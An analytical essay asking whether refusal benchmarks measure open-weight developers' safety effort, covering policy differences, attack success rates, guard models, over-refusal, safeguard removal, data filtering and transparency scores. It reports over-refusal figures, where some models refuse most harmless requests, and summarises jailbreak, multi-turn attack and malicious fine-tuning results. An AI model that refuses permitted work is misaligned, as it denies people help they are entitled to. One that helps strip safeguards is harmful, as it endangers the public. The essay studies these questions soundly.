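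Without a developer's behavior policy, an analyst has to use the rules that lawyers wrote for users to infer what the developer wanted its model to refuse. Those rules may be stricter than the model's training because they also serve to shift liability. Meta's Llama license, for instance, requires users to indemnify the company against claims arising from their use of the model.

### Every benchmark has its own policy

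Every safety test applies a content policy, because someone has to decide which answers count as harmful. HarmBench drew its policy from the rules of four American companies. In the Huawei study, Li and colleagues used Qwen3Guard's standard instructions, under which the judge classifies answers "based on our safety policy". That policy is Alibaba's, so the study scored all thirteen families by Alibaba's view of what is unsafe. Any advantage this gave Qwen3-Next can't have been decisive, since GPT-OSS and Gemma 3 also reached the top three and the older Qwen models did not.

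At Cisco, Chang and colleagues found that attacks involving manipulation, misinformation and malicious code had consistently high success rates. Around the release of Mistral Large 2, Mistral's policies had no specific rules on risks to society, a category that includes manipulation and deception, and relied on a general ban on illegal content. So some of the answers counted against the model may not have broken any of Mistral's published rules.

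Two developers can enforce their own rules equally well and still get very different ASRs. Suppose a test has 100 prompts. Developers A and B both forbid 40 of them, and only A forbids the other 60. Each model refuses 95% of what its developer forbids and answers everything else. Model A answers 5 prompts, so its ASR is 5%. Model B answers 2 of the 40 prompts its developer forbids and all 60 of the others, so its ASR is 62%, about twelve times as high. On the 40 prompts that both developers forbid, each model answers 2, so both have an ASR of 5%.

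In general, under the same assumptions,

ASR = 1 − s × r

where s is the share of the prompts that the developer forbids and r is the share of those that its model refuses. A tester sees only the ASR. A result of 62% fits a developer that forbids 40% of the prompts and enforces its rules well (r = 0.95), but it fits equally well a developer that forbids everything and enforces its rules badly (r = 0.38).

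Mistral's results in Cisco's tests give a rough idea of how much of a poor score policy could explain. On single messages, Mistral Large 2 had an ASR of 22%. If the model refused 95% of what Mistral forbade, Mistral must have permitted about 18% of the prompts, which is plausible given the company's views on moderation. In conversation the ASR was 93%, and by the same calculation Mistral must have permitted 92% of what the attackers asked for, which is implausible. A developer's policy doesn't change when a user sends a second message, so unless the conversations covered very different topics, most of the increase was a failure to enforce whatever rules Mistral had. The same reasoning applies to Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek, whose rates also rose by more than 60 points.

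### AIR-Bench 2024

AIR-Bench 2024, the prompt set that Zhou and colleagues used on DeepSeek's distilled Llama, is unusual in stating where its policy comes from. Its prompts follow the AIR 2024 taxonomy, so each one traces back to a government or company rule. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) treats this as a strength because it makes clear whose values define harm, but criticizes the benchmark for testing models only in isolation and with single messages.

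The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM AIR Benchmark* (2025) gives October 2025 results for four of the five developers, omitting Mistral. The best possible score is 1. Google's entry is the closed Gemini 2.5 Pro, so its scores are only indirect evidence about Gemma.

| Risk group | Alibaba (Qwen3 235B) | Google (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | Meta (Llama 4 Maverick) | DeepSeek (R1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
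| System and operational | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.28 |
| Content safety | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Societal | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Legal and rights-related | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.59 |
| Average | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.48 |

The averages give the four groups equal weight, although the taxonomy has 38 risks in the first group and 145 in the last. Weighting by the number of risks would raise all four scores by three to five points without changing their order.

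DeepSeek's platform terms were among the broadest of the nine developers', yet R1 has the lowest score here in every group. This is the opposite of what we would expect if published rules determined what models refuse. Even on the generous assumption that DeepSeek forbade only 70% of the benchmark's prompts, R1 would have scored about 0.67 if it had refused 95% of those, well above its actual 0.48. DeepSeek could answer that the terms applied to its hosted service, where filters might block some requests, and that its license for downloaded models was narrower. But the comparison does not support the idea that R1 scored badly because DeepSeek's published rules are permissive.

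Google and Meta show a milder mismatch between policies and scores. Google's 2024 policies addressed only two or three of the categories in the societal group, yet Gemini scored slightly higher on that group than Llama. Meta's Llama license was relatively detailed on system and operational risks, such as cyberattacks and automated decisions, but Llama scored only 0.55 on them. A close match was unlikely because the policies are more than a year older than some of the models. Still, *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* warns that such policy coverage doesn't indicate how much a company does to reduce risk, and the scores are consistent with that warning.

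### Political content

Some of the rules Chinese developers follow have no counterpart in American or European policies. China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, adopted in July 2023, require providers to act against illegal uses. Regulatory guidance from February 2024 lists 31 safety risks that developers must guard against, which according to Klyman include subverting state power, endangering national security, and spreading false and harmful information. DeepSeek's terms repeat much of this language and forbid users to generate content "damaging the honor and interests of the state". Özcan and colleagues note that the Interim Measures apply to both open and closed models, and that they focus on content control and similar issues more than on concerns specific to advanced AI, such as testing for unexpected behavior.

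Making a model comply with Chinese rules takes staff, training data and testing. That work is unlikely to raise a model's score on HarmBench, which uses an American list of harms. It might raise the score on AIR-Bench, whose taxonomy includes a category called "disrupting social order" that only DeepSeek and Baidu covered among the nine developers. But this category can explain only a little of Qwen's high score on societal risks. It is one of 14 in that group, so if all 14 had equal weight, a model that refused every prompt in it would gain at most seven points over a model that refused none. Qwen leads DeepSeek's R1 by 35 points, and both companies work under the same Chinese rules.

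Refusals are also only part of political control. A model can instead answer with the official account of an event, which a refusal count would record as ordinary helpfulness. NIST's evaluation of DeepSeek looked at Chinese Communist Party narratives in the models' answers.

Chinese regulation treats training for political compliance as part of safety. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* describes the pressure on companies to avoid topics such as "undermining national unity" as censorship, and adds that covering more risk categories isn't necessarily a good thing. An estimate of how much developers invest in preventing harm to people should exclude work that shields a government from criticism. But companies have no reason to separate that work from harm prevention. The official list of 31 risks mixes them, and the same team may write training examples for both. If Alibaba or DeepSeek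 published a safety budget, part of it could be money spent on political control, and outsiders would have trouble working out how much.

### Safeguards outside the model

Developers also disagree about where to put safeguards. In a passage that Chang and colleagues quote, Meta tells developers who use its models that they are "in the driver seat to tailor safety for their use case". Meta publishes a guard model, Llama Guard, to help them. Mistral similarly leaves much of its moderation to users. Google and Alibaba also have guard models, ShieldGemma and Qwen3Guard. In the setup that Li and colleagues used, Qwen3Guard reads a user's question and a model's answer, labels the answer safe or unsafe, names the type of harm and records whether the answer was a refusal.

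Tests of the bare model leave all of this out, which is unfair to a developer that deliberately keeps its main model permissive and puts its safety budget into the guard. But including the guard can credit the wrong developer, because guard models also work with models from other families. If someone ran Qwen3Guard with a Llama model, Llama would look safer because of work that Alibaba paid for.

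There is also a good case for testing bare models, because many people who deploy them never add a guard. Klyman found "little evidence" that cloud providers and other platforms offering outside developers' models had used the available filtering tools to enforce those developers' policies. That finding dates from 2024 and doesn't cover every company that builds on an open-weight model, so the share of deployers using a guard today could be higher.

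How much a guard reduces harm depends heavily on the share of deployers who install it. Suppose a model has an ASR of 60% and its guard catches 80% of the harmful answers, which lowers the ASR to 12%. If only one deployer in ten installs the guard, and all deployers receive the same requests, the average ASR across them is 0.1 × 12% + 0.9 × 60% = 55.2%. A developer that spent the same money on training and lowered the bare model's ASR to 40% would have protected far more people, though the guard may represent just as much effort. To measure effort, testers should report each model's results with and without its developer's own guard. The bare model's score is probably the better estimate of how much harm reaches users, unless most deployers turn out to use a guard.

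### A test limited to shared rules

Testers could fix the problem in the worked example by keeping only the prompts that all five developers forbid, since a harmful answer to one of those is a failure by every developer's standards.

The taxonomy in *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* gives testers a starting list. The paper found four categories in every company policy it examined: unauthorized privacy violations, the misuse of sensitive data, harassment, and other criminal activity. A fifth, child sexual abuse material, was missing only from Baidu's. Two more, the celebration of suffering and the sale of sexual content, were missing only from DeepSeek's model license. So Meta, Google, Mistral and DeepSeek had at least five categories in common. Alibaba isn't included because its policies were too general to analyze. The newest downloadable models use the MIT License or Apache 2.0,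 which forbid no content. For those models, testers would have to use the companies' platform terms or ask each company what it trained its model to refuse.

Developers can prohibit the same category of content but have different rules about what it covers. The taxonomy divides harassment into 11 types, including threats, trolling and cursing, and no company's policy named more than six. Testers would therefore need to limit their prompts to the central cases of each category, such as a credible threat against a named person, and have each developer confirm in advance that its model should refuse them.

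Refusal rates can be a poor measure of a developer's care even when a test covers only one subject. In *RefusalBench* (2026), which tests models on biological research, Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6% of the time, DeepSeek R1 never refused, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused 97.2% of the time. Some of the prompts were harmless, and Claude refused those 91.7% of the time. When the same prompts were framed differently, Mistral refused 35.6% of the time and DeepSeek 31.1%, so both models are capable of refusing. These figures don't show which company was more careful, because the companies had not agreed that a model should refuse the prompts.

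The AIR-Bench results come closer to the proposed test. The legal and rights-related group contains three of the four universal categories (the two on privacy and the one on other crime). If policy differences explained the gaps between developers, the gaps should shrink in this group, but they hardly do. Qwen leads R1 by 29 points there and by 31 points on average, and the order of the four developers is the same. In the content safety group, which includes harassment and child sexual abuse, R1 is again last, 19 points behind the next model. However, Llama and Gemini change places between groups, and their scores are close enough that policy could account for the difference. Both groups are imperfect substitutes for the proposed test because they also contain categories on which the companies disagree.

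The closest evidence for Mistral is Enkrypt AI's test of the Pixtral models. They did badly on weapons and child sexual abuse, and Mistral's terms prohibited content on both, so the company can't attribute the results to a more permissive policy. The comparison included no models from the other four developers, so it doesn't show whether those would have done better.

Even a well-designed shared test would be limited to the categories every company forbids, which tend to be long-established risks. Tong and colleagues found that nearly all models already do well on these. Scores would therefore be close together, and developers would get no credit for investing in newer or rarer dangers. Testers could add a second score for how well each model enforces its own developer's full policy. A company could raise that score by forbidding less, so testers would have to publish the number of prompts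 each developer forbids alongside it.

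## Whether default refusals measure safety effort

Even a comparison of models of the same size and age, on requests that every developer forbids, would only show which model refuses more. Inferring that its developer invested more in safety also requires the fourth premise, that refusals rise with effort. There is good reason to doubt that premise, because training a model to make basic refusals takes little effort.

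### What a basic refusal costs

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, measured how much safety data a model needs. They fine-tuned three small models, two first-generation Llamas and Falcon, on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus 100 to 2,000 harmful requests paired with safe responses. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 wrote the responses, most of them refusals, and the training ran on two graphics processors. The researchers checked by hand how a Llama model trained without the safety examples answered 50 malicious instructions, and found 44 of the answers unsafe. Adding as few as 100 safety examples made the model's answers less harmful, and 500 to 1,000 made them substantially less harmful, without lowering its scores on general benchmarks.

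Researchers have since found similar numbers for models that reason at length. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) tried between 100 and 2,000 safety examples and found about 1,000 sufficient, which is also the number in *STAR-1* (2025). In *R1-ACT* (2025), safety training for an eight-billion-parameter model took 90 minutes on a single graphics processor. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) suggests that so little training may be enough because a model already has knowledge about safety from pretraining, and safety training mostly activates it. It calls the result surface-level safety.

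Choosing the right examples can be harder than training on them. In *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025), training on 40,000 safety examples lowered attack success rates from 19–38% to 1–2.5%. The researchers got comparable results with 700 of those examples, but they needed all 40,000 to choose from and a new selection method. Simpler methods needed 5,616 or 21,566 examples. Now that the data and the method are public, another developer could get much the same result with far less work.

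Training a model to resist a sustained attack seems to take much more investment, although the evidence is indirect. In the Cisco tests, Microsoft's Phi-4 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20b had the lowest attack success rates on single messages but did far worse in conversation. Both companies could easily afford a few thousand more training examples. If that were enough to protect a model in conversation, at least one of the eight developers would probably have done it, although they may have known how and given it low priority. Bianchi and colleagues tested only direct requests and expected experts to find jailbreaks for their models.

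Basic refusals take little work to train, so failing to refuse plain requests is better evidence about a developer's effort than succeeding. If 95% of high-effort developers and 80% of low-effort developers passed a test of plain requests, and the two kinds were equally common, a pass would raise the probability of high effort only from 50% to 54%. A failure would raise the probability of low effort from 50% to 80%. Mistral's early models fit this pattern, since they did badly and the company had done little refusal training.

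### Refusing too much

A model that refused every request would have an attack success rate of zero, but it would be useless. *XSTest* (2023), by Paul Röttger and colleagues, tests for a milder form of this problem. It has 250 harmless prompts of ten types, many of which resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about where to shoot a photo. An early version of the paper highlighted exaggerated refusals by Llama 2 when it ran with Meta's original system prompt. Some of Llama 2's large lead over DeepSeek in 2023 may therefore reflect general caution.

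Bianchi and colleagues ran 50 of these prompts on their own models. The model trained with 2,000 safety examples responded to more than half of them with exaggerated caution. The researchers suspected that their training data had too few harmless requests that sound harmful, and *Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) notes that the data had none.

Reducing over-refusal takes extra work and can raise the attack success rate (ASR). In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, models trained without harmless examples had ASRs of 1.3 to 2.0%, but refused as many as 54.7% of harmless requests. Adding harmless examples greatly reduced over-refusal but raised the ASR to between 4.0 and 7.3%, so a ranking by ASR alone would put the models trained without these examples ahead of the others.

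Subtracting the over-refusal rate from the share of harmful requests handled safely gives a fairer comparison. The most over-cautious model would score 98.7 − 54.7 = 44 points at an ASR of 1.3%. A model with an ASR of 7.3% would score higher if it refused fewer than about 49% of harmless requests. The subtraction treats both kinds of error as equally bad, which few people would accept for requests about weapons, but it shows the trade-off.

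The hospital-robot study has the largest set of paired results. Nakao and Takemoto had GPT-5.4 rewrite each of their 270 harmful instructions as a harmless one of similar length and structure. They ruled out simple negation, so "ignore the alarm" could not become "do not ignore the alarm". On average, the 72 models refused 11.9% of the harmless instructions, and 44 models refused fewer than 10%.

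Llama-3.2-3B had the highest refusal rate in the study, 57.0%. Like every other Llama model tested, it also broke the rules on more than 60% of the harmful instructions. It apparently refused harmless instructions more often than harmful ones, so its refusals are not evidence of careful safety training.

Across all 72 models, the rank correlation between violations and over-refusals was −0.099, too small to distinguish from zero. Nakao and Takemoto conclude that the safer models didn't get their results by refusing everything, which is a point in favor of refusal tests. However, the 95% interval runs from roughly −0.32 to 0.14, so a weak trade-off is still possible. Two effects could also cancel out, because better training reduces both kinds of error, while greater caution reduces violations but increases over-refusals.

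Within the Claude and Gemini families, versions with fewer violations usually refused more harmless instructions. The correlation between violations and these refusals was −0.89 among the seven Claude models and −0.82 among the seven Gemini models. Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of the harmless instructions, and Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 46.3%. When a new version of a model gets a better safety score, its developer may only have made it more cautious.

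Greater caution doesn't guarantee more safety. Nakao and Takemoto added a short reminder to act responsibly to the prompts of the 17 models with the worst violation rates. Their average violation rate fell only from 90.1% to 84.6%. Google's small MedGemma went from refusing 7.0% of harmless instructions to refusing 96.3%, but like the other 16 models, it still broke the rules on more than 70% of the harmful ones.

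*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) reports a different pattern in ordinary text requests. DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 refused only 3.9% and 5.4% of 340 harmless prompts. But among the four models tested, those that refused few harmless prompts also tended to refuse few harmful ones, though four models are too few to establish a rule. R1 and Llama 3.3 did poorly against jailbreaks in other studies, perhaps partly because their developers worked to keep them from refusing too readily.

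### What refusals hide

In May 2026 the Financial Times reported that refusals can be removed from open-weight models within minutes (carried by The Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*). A default refusal test does not show what a model can do once its refusals are removed.

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this for Llama 3 models of one to 405 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models of 0.5 to 72 billion. The researchers, from the nonprofit FAR.AI, tested each model before and after removing its safeguards. They estimated its "effective dangerous capabilities" as

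capability = accuracy × compliance

where accuracy is the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons or cyberattacks, and compliance is the share of dangerous requests that the model answers. The safety gap is the amount by which this product rises once the safeguards are gone.

Most of the original Llama models complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests about biology, though Llama 3.3 70B complied with many more. After the researchers removed the safeguards, compliance rose to as much as 95%, while accuracy barely changed. Meta's safety training had changed which requests the models answered without removing their knowledge.

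The refusals had hidden more danger in the larger models. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama to about 85% for the largest. At 95% compliance, that would give capability scores of 0.52 and 0.81. These scores understate the difference, because guessing among the four options gives 25% accuracy. The smallest model was about 30 points above guessing and the largest was about 60. With safeguards in place, nearly all the models scored below 0.05 regardless of size, so a refusal test would have made the most and least dangerous models look about equally safe.

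Dombrowski and colleagues found the same pattern in Qwen2.5, but two families may not represent the rest. Their measure is also a proxy, because the knowledge questions are harmless and a model that answers them correctly might still be unable to help with a real attack.

The safety gap is also a poor measure of effort. A model that never learned to refuse would have no gap, because removing its safeguards would change nothing. Safety work can also move the gap in either direction, since good refusal training widens it and successful removal of dangerous knowledge narrows it. A model's capability without safeguards is more informative, because a developer can lower it only by changing what the model knows or by building a weaker model.

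### Safety work outside refusal training

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering a model's training data keeps dangerous knowledge out of the model. The team, from the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on a complete dataset and some on filtered versions. The main filter used a keyword search to clear more than 90% of documents for training, then a small classifier to remove any of the rest that it flagged as containing knowledge related to biological weapons.

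The filtered models did much worse on questions about biological threats and no worse on unrelated tasks. This remained true when the researchers tried to retrain the knowledge into them with up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. They were more than ten times as resistant to this retraining as models with the best safeguards added after training. However, a filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, and none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined such prompts with retraining.

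The filtering took about a day and a half on 80 graphics processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. The refusal training in *R1-ACT* took 1.5 processor-hours on a less powerful processor. Filtering still used less than 1% of the computation for training the model. That share should be smaller for larger models, since the computation for filtering depends on the amount of text, while the computation for training also rises with model size. The risk of error may be a greater burden. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that a developer may discover a bad filter only after a long training run and have to start again.

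A refusal test could even penalize this work. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the usual instruction training, so a model whose only safeguard was filtered training data would not have learned to refuse. It could score worse on HarmBench than a model trained on unfiltered data and 1,000 refusal examples.

Filtering doesn't always work, so a developer can also make an effort that has no visible result. OpenAI filtered dangerous material from the training data of gpt-oss and roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction in biology data. The two models did about equally well on biology. Casper and colleagues conclude from this and other studies that filtering works better for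 whole scientific fields than for toxic language or very narrow topics.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI also did safety work that refusal scores don't measure. They argue that refusal tests have "one key flaw", which is that they cover only the version the developer released. Before releasing gpt-oss, they built private versions that no longer refused and trained them to be as capable as possible in biology and cyberattacks, to estimate what an expert attacker with a computing budget of at least a million dollars could achieve.

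On one set of biology questions, the ordinary gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, while the modified version scored higher than human experts. The modified version was still weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 on almost every biology test, and o3 was below the company's threshold for high risk. The modified gpt-oss was slightly stronger overall than DeepSeek R1, Qwen3 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, but Wallace and colleagues didn't modify those models in the same way, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), an internal safety group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached the high-risk level.

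These tests helped OpenAI decide whether to release gpt-oss, but they didn't change the model. If OpenAI had skipped them and released it anyway, every refusal test would have given the same result.

Refusal tests also leave out models that a developer decides not to release. A person close to Meta told the Financial Times that the company assesses its open models before release and holds back any that pose a "catastrophic" risk unless it finds adequate safeguards. If Meta has ever held back a model for this reason, refusal tests would not reflect what may have been its most expensive safety decision.

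### The case for testing refusals

Zico Kolter, co-founder and chief scientist of the AI safety startup Gray Swan, argues that default behavior matters. The company launched a public tracker of AI risks in December 2026, and iAfrica quotes him on businesses that run an open-weight model on their own machines: "you want to know that by default, it has reasonable alignment built in". Such a business doesn't want to remove the refusals, and it may lack the skill or money to add its own. If it puts the model into a customer-service tool or a homework app, the developer's refusals may be the only ones its users get.

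Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, takes nearly the opposite view. In CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, he calls the safeguards on open-weight models "effectively meaningless" because people can bypass them. He is largely right about determined attackers, but not about a teenager using a school's chatbot. Attackers may not need to modify a model themselves, since Casper and colleagues report that thousands of versions with disabled safeguards are already available.

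Kolter's argument is a good reason to test refusals and publish the results, but it doesn't make refusals a measure of effort, because a refusal that took the developer little work protects the teenager just as well as one that took a lot. At most, the argument strengthens the case against developers whose models fail on plain requests, since they left out a protection that takes little work and that ordinary users need.

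### Measurements closer to effort

Pairing harmful requests with harmless ones would be an easy way to improve refusal tests. Scale AI's *Fortress* has more than 1,010 expert-written adversarial prompts on weapons, political violence and crime, each matched with a harmless counterpart. It reports separate scores for risk and over-refusal. A developer can easily improve one score by making the model more or less cautious, but improving both takes better training. Even then, the developer could be using published training methods.

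Measuring the cost of an attack would distinguish between models that all refuse plain requests. The nonprofit FAR.AI ran 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques against each of four closed models (*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). It looked for universal jailbreaks, which succeed on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology. Finding one cost about $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, which puts the cost of finding one for either model above $14,200.

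These differences are more likely than a gap of a few points on a plain refusal test to reflect sustained work, because FAR.AI used publicly documented attacks that some developers had already learned to stop. But the figures measure the attacker's costs, which won't necessarily double if a developer spends twice as much on safety. For an open-weight model, the figures would also apply only to people who leave the safeguards in place.

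Testers could look for signs of filtering by comparing a model's dangerous knowledge with its general ability, as Wallace and colleagues did with gpt-oss and o4-mini. If a Gemma model knows much less about dangerous biology than Llama and Qwen models that match it in other sciences, Google probably filtered its training data. No difference would be harder to interpret, because gpt-oss showed none even though OpenAI had filtered its data.

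The most direct evidence of each developer's safety effort would be a record of the processor-hours it spent on filtering and safety training, the share of documents it removed, the number of people who tested the model, and how long they had before release. O'Brien and colleagues published the processor-hours and the share of documents removed for their filtering, so another developer's work could be compared with theirs without sending either model a harmful request. Casper and colleagues found that developers' model documentation often omits both the amount of data filtered and the computation used to filter it.

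## Safety work the developers disclose, and whether it matches behavior

If developers published how many people worked on a model's safety and how much data and computing power they used, outsiders could compare those figures with test results. Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index tracks how much of this information companies disclose. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies, including all five developers compared here, on 100 indicators worth one point each.

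The team scored one flagship model per company, chosen as of May 2025. The models were Llama 4, Qwen 3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Mistral Medium 3. The last two are closed, so their scores are only indirect evidence about Gemma and Mistral's downloadable models. Kevin Klyman, a lead author, took a job at Google in October 2025. According to the paper, the scores were final by then and another author reviewed his work.

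### Staff, money and computing time

Two of the indicators cover information that would help show what developers invest in safety. A company earns one point for publishing an organization chart with the number of people in each team, and another for publishing what the model cost to build. Stanford CRFM, the research center behind the index, illustrates the first with an invented company that has 24 people working on safety. None of the five developers earned either point. Only AI21 Labs, IBM and Writer published an organization chart, and only IBM and Writer published a cost.

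Even those costs don't show what a company spends on safety. IBM had the highest score in the index's history, 95 out of 100, but its cost estimate for a model with eight billion parameters, which Wan and colleagues quote, doesn't list safety separately. It divides the $10 million total into $4 million for processing data and $2 million each for preliminary experiments, the final pretraining run and post-training.

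A third indicator covers how a company divides its computing power among teams or stages of training. Of the five companies, only DeepSeek earned this point. According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the V3 model took 2,664,000 processor-hours of pretraining, 119,000 of training on longer texts, and 5,000 of post-training. Building R1 from the V3 base model took about 147,000 more. Roughly 101,000 of those went to an experimental version called R1-Zero, 41,000 to R1 itself, and 5,000 to creating training examples.

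DeepSeek doesn't report safety training separately, but refusal training for V3 can't have taken more than the 5,000 hours it reports for post-training, which is about 0.2% of total training time.

A lot of refusal training could fit within this limit. R1-ACT took only 1.5 processor-hours to train refusals into an eight-billion-parameter model. V3 has 671 billion parameters, about 84 times as many, so the same training would take about 126 hours if time grew in proportion to size. DeepSeek could have repeated it nearly 40 times within its 5,000 hours. The published hours also leave out staff, failed experiments and testing before release, and a developer that took safety seriously might spend more on those than on the final training run.

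### Risks, tests and release decisions

Ten other indicators concern the risks a company considered and the safeguards it built into the model, and seven more concern monitoring after release. This table converts the published percentages into points:

| Developer | Model scored | Who prepared the report | Risks (of 5) | Safeguards (of 5) | Monitoring (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 2.5 | Google | 1 | 2 | 3 |
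| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1 | Index team | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Meta | Llama 4 | Meta | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Mistral | Mistral Medium 3 | Index team | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3 | Index team | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Google, DeepSeek and Meta each earned a point for listing the risks they had considered. None of the five developers earned the point for testing a model for such risks and publishing the results when they released it. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI did. By contrast, 12 of the 13 companies published tests of what their models can do. Wan and colleagues suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results could expose the company to lawsuits.

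None of the five developers published risk results from both before and after safety training. In Stanford CRFM's sample answer, an invented company reports that attacks seeking misinformation succeeded 80% of the time before its mitigations and 2% afterwards. Real figures of this kind would be better evidence of a developer's work than a final attack success rate, because they would separate the effect of safety training from any tendency to refuse that the model already had.

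Google earned its two points for safeguards by listing its post-training mitigations and describing how it protects the model's weights from theft. It also told the index team that it may release a model in steps, first to its own staff, then to trusted testers, then to a small share of users. That approach can't work the same way for Gemma, because anyone can download the weights as soon as Google publishes them. For Gemma 3, Chang and colleagues quote Google's references to "rigorous safety protocols" and a "low risk level" for misuse. Readers can't tell from either phrase how many people worked on the model or what results would have stopped the release.

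Meta was more open about its data than about its safeguards. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* cites Meta's statement that the training data for Llama 4 included public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's interactions with its chatbot. But Meta earned no points for safeguards. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* notes that the company released no technical report for Llama 4. Özcan and colleagues add that Meta published no assessment of Llama 4 against its own safety framework, and that the framework doesn't commit it to publishing one.

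Meta had disclosed more about Llama 2, whose technical report listed the risks that its safety training targeted. In 2026 it published a safety report on Muse Spark, a closed model. How much Meta discloses therefore varies by model, and an analyst's impression of the company would depend on which release they examined.

DeepSeek listed the mitigations it used in R1's post-training. It also claims to remove raw data containing hate speech, pornography or violence, and to use algorithms and manual review to reduce the effect of biased data on the model's values. Stanford CRFM gave no point for the techniques behind this because DeepSeek didn't explain them.

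Mistral's only point for safeguards was for protecting its weights from theft, which doesn't affect how the model responds to harmful requests. The company publishes the harm categories that its moderation service detects, but Stanford CRFM didn't accept these as a list of the risks Mistral considered while developing Medium 3. Mistral earned no point for promising to stress-test its models for their ability to produce child sexual abuse material, because it didn't describe any particular mitigation.

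Alibaba received no credit in any of the three areas. Like DeepSeek and Mistral, it also published no risk thresholds, meaning the level of danger at which a company would delay or cancel a release. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether any test result would have stopped these three developers from releasing a model.

### How much a disclosure score reveals

The index measures transparency, so a company can earn points by disclosing that it doesn't take a safety measure. Under Stanford CRFM's rules, a developer gets the point for listing post-training mitigations even if it reports using none. A developer can also earn points by saying that it has no risk thresholds or has hired nobody to evaluate risks. Mistral's old statement that its open models were "not tuned for safety" is the sort of disclosure that earns points under these rules, and the company's score might have been higher if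 it had said the same about Medium 3.

The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts into the index. Google and Meta wrote their own reports. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral didn't, so the index team searched for public information on them with the help of an AI agent. On 16 indicators for Alibaba, the agent found relevant information that the team members had missed, and on another 16 the reverse was true. Both may have missed other information. After companies saw their first results, discussions with the team raised scores by nearly ten points on average. Some of Google's lead over Alibaba could therefore come from Google's participation.

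Most of the five developers have similar overall transparency scores. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives DeepSeek 32 and Alibaba 26. AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque* gives Meta 31 and Mistral 18, down from 60 and 55 the year before. Google, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba were in a middle group of seven companies that averaged 36.

Meta and Mistral didn't necessarily become that much more secretive in one year, because Wan and colleagues had replaced or changed 91 of the 100 indicators and made several of them stricter. The index also gives safety a fairly small weight. DeepSeek's total is one point higher than Meta's, but DeepSeek earned four points to Meta's two on computing power, which is little evidence of how either company handles harmful requests.

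The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is closer to a judgment of safety practice. But its winter 2025 grades, the closest in time to the Cisco tests, ranged only from D− to D for Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek, too narrow a range to predict much about behavior. The grades are also partly based on behavior, because the institute includes safety benchmark results among its indicators. Agreement between the grades and a refusal test would therefore be weaker evidence than agreement between two independent measures.

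### Checking Cisco's account of the technical reports

Chang and colleagues wrote that Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft had described steps to make malicious fine-tuning less likely, meaning the retraining of an open-weight model so that it helps with harmful requests. They said Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral "did not acknowledge safety or security in their technical reports".

The two halves of this claim set different standards, so a developer that discusses safety at length without mentioning fine-tuning belongs in neither group. Zhipu AI, the eighth developer in the tests, is one example. It evaluated its GLM-4.5 model on safety benchmarks and reported strong results in some categories and "room for improvement" in others. Chang and colleagues also don't quote any of the passages on fine-tuning, so readers can't tell from their report whether the four companies described substantial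 work or only stated good intentions.

Chang and colleagues are inconsistent about Mistral. They claim that it didn't acknowledge safety, but they also quote a limitations section in which Mistral warns that Mistral Large 2 "does not have any moderation mechanisms", and they cite the same document for both. The warning acknowledges safety, though it isn't evidence of safety work. It also helps deployers by showing them that they need to add protection.

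The claim about DeepSeek is too broad if it refers to the whole company. For V3.1, released in August 2025, Chang and colleagues relied on the 2024 technical report for the original V3. By the time they published, DeepSeek had listed risks and mitigations for R1, which earned it two points in Stanford's index. The V3 report may still have left safety out, and DeepSeek may have neglected safety for V3 even though it discussed it for R1.

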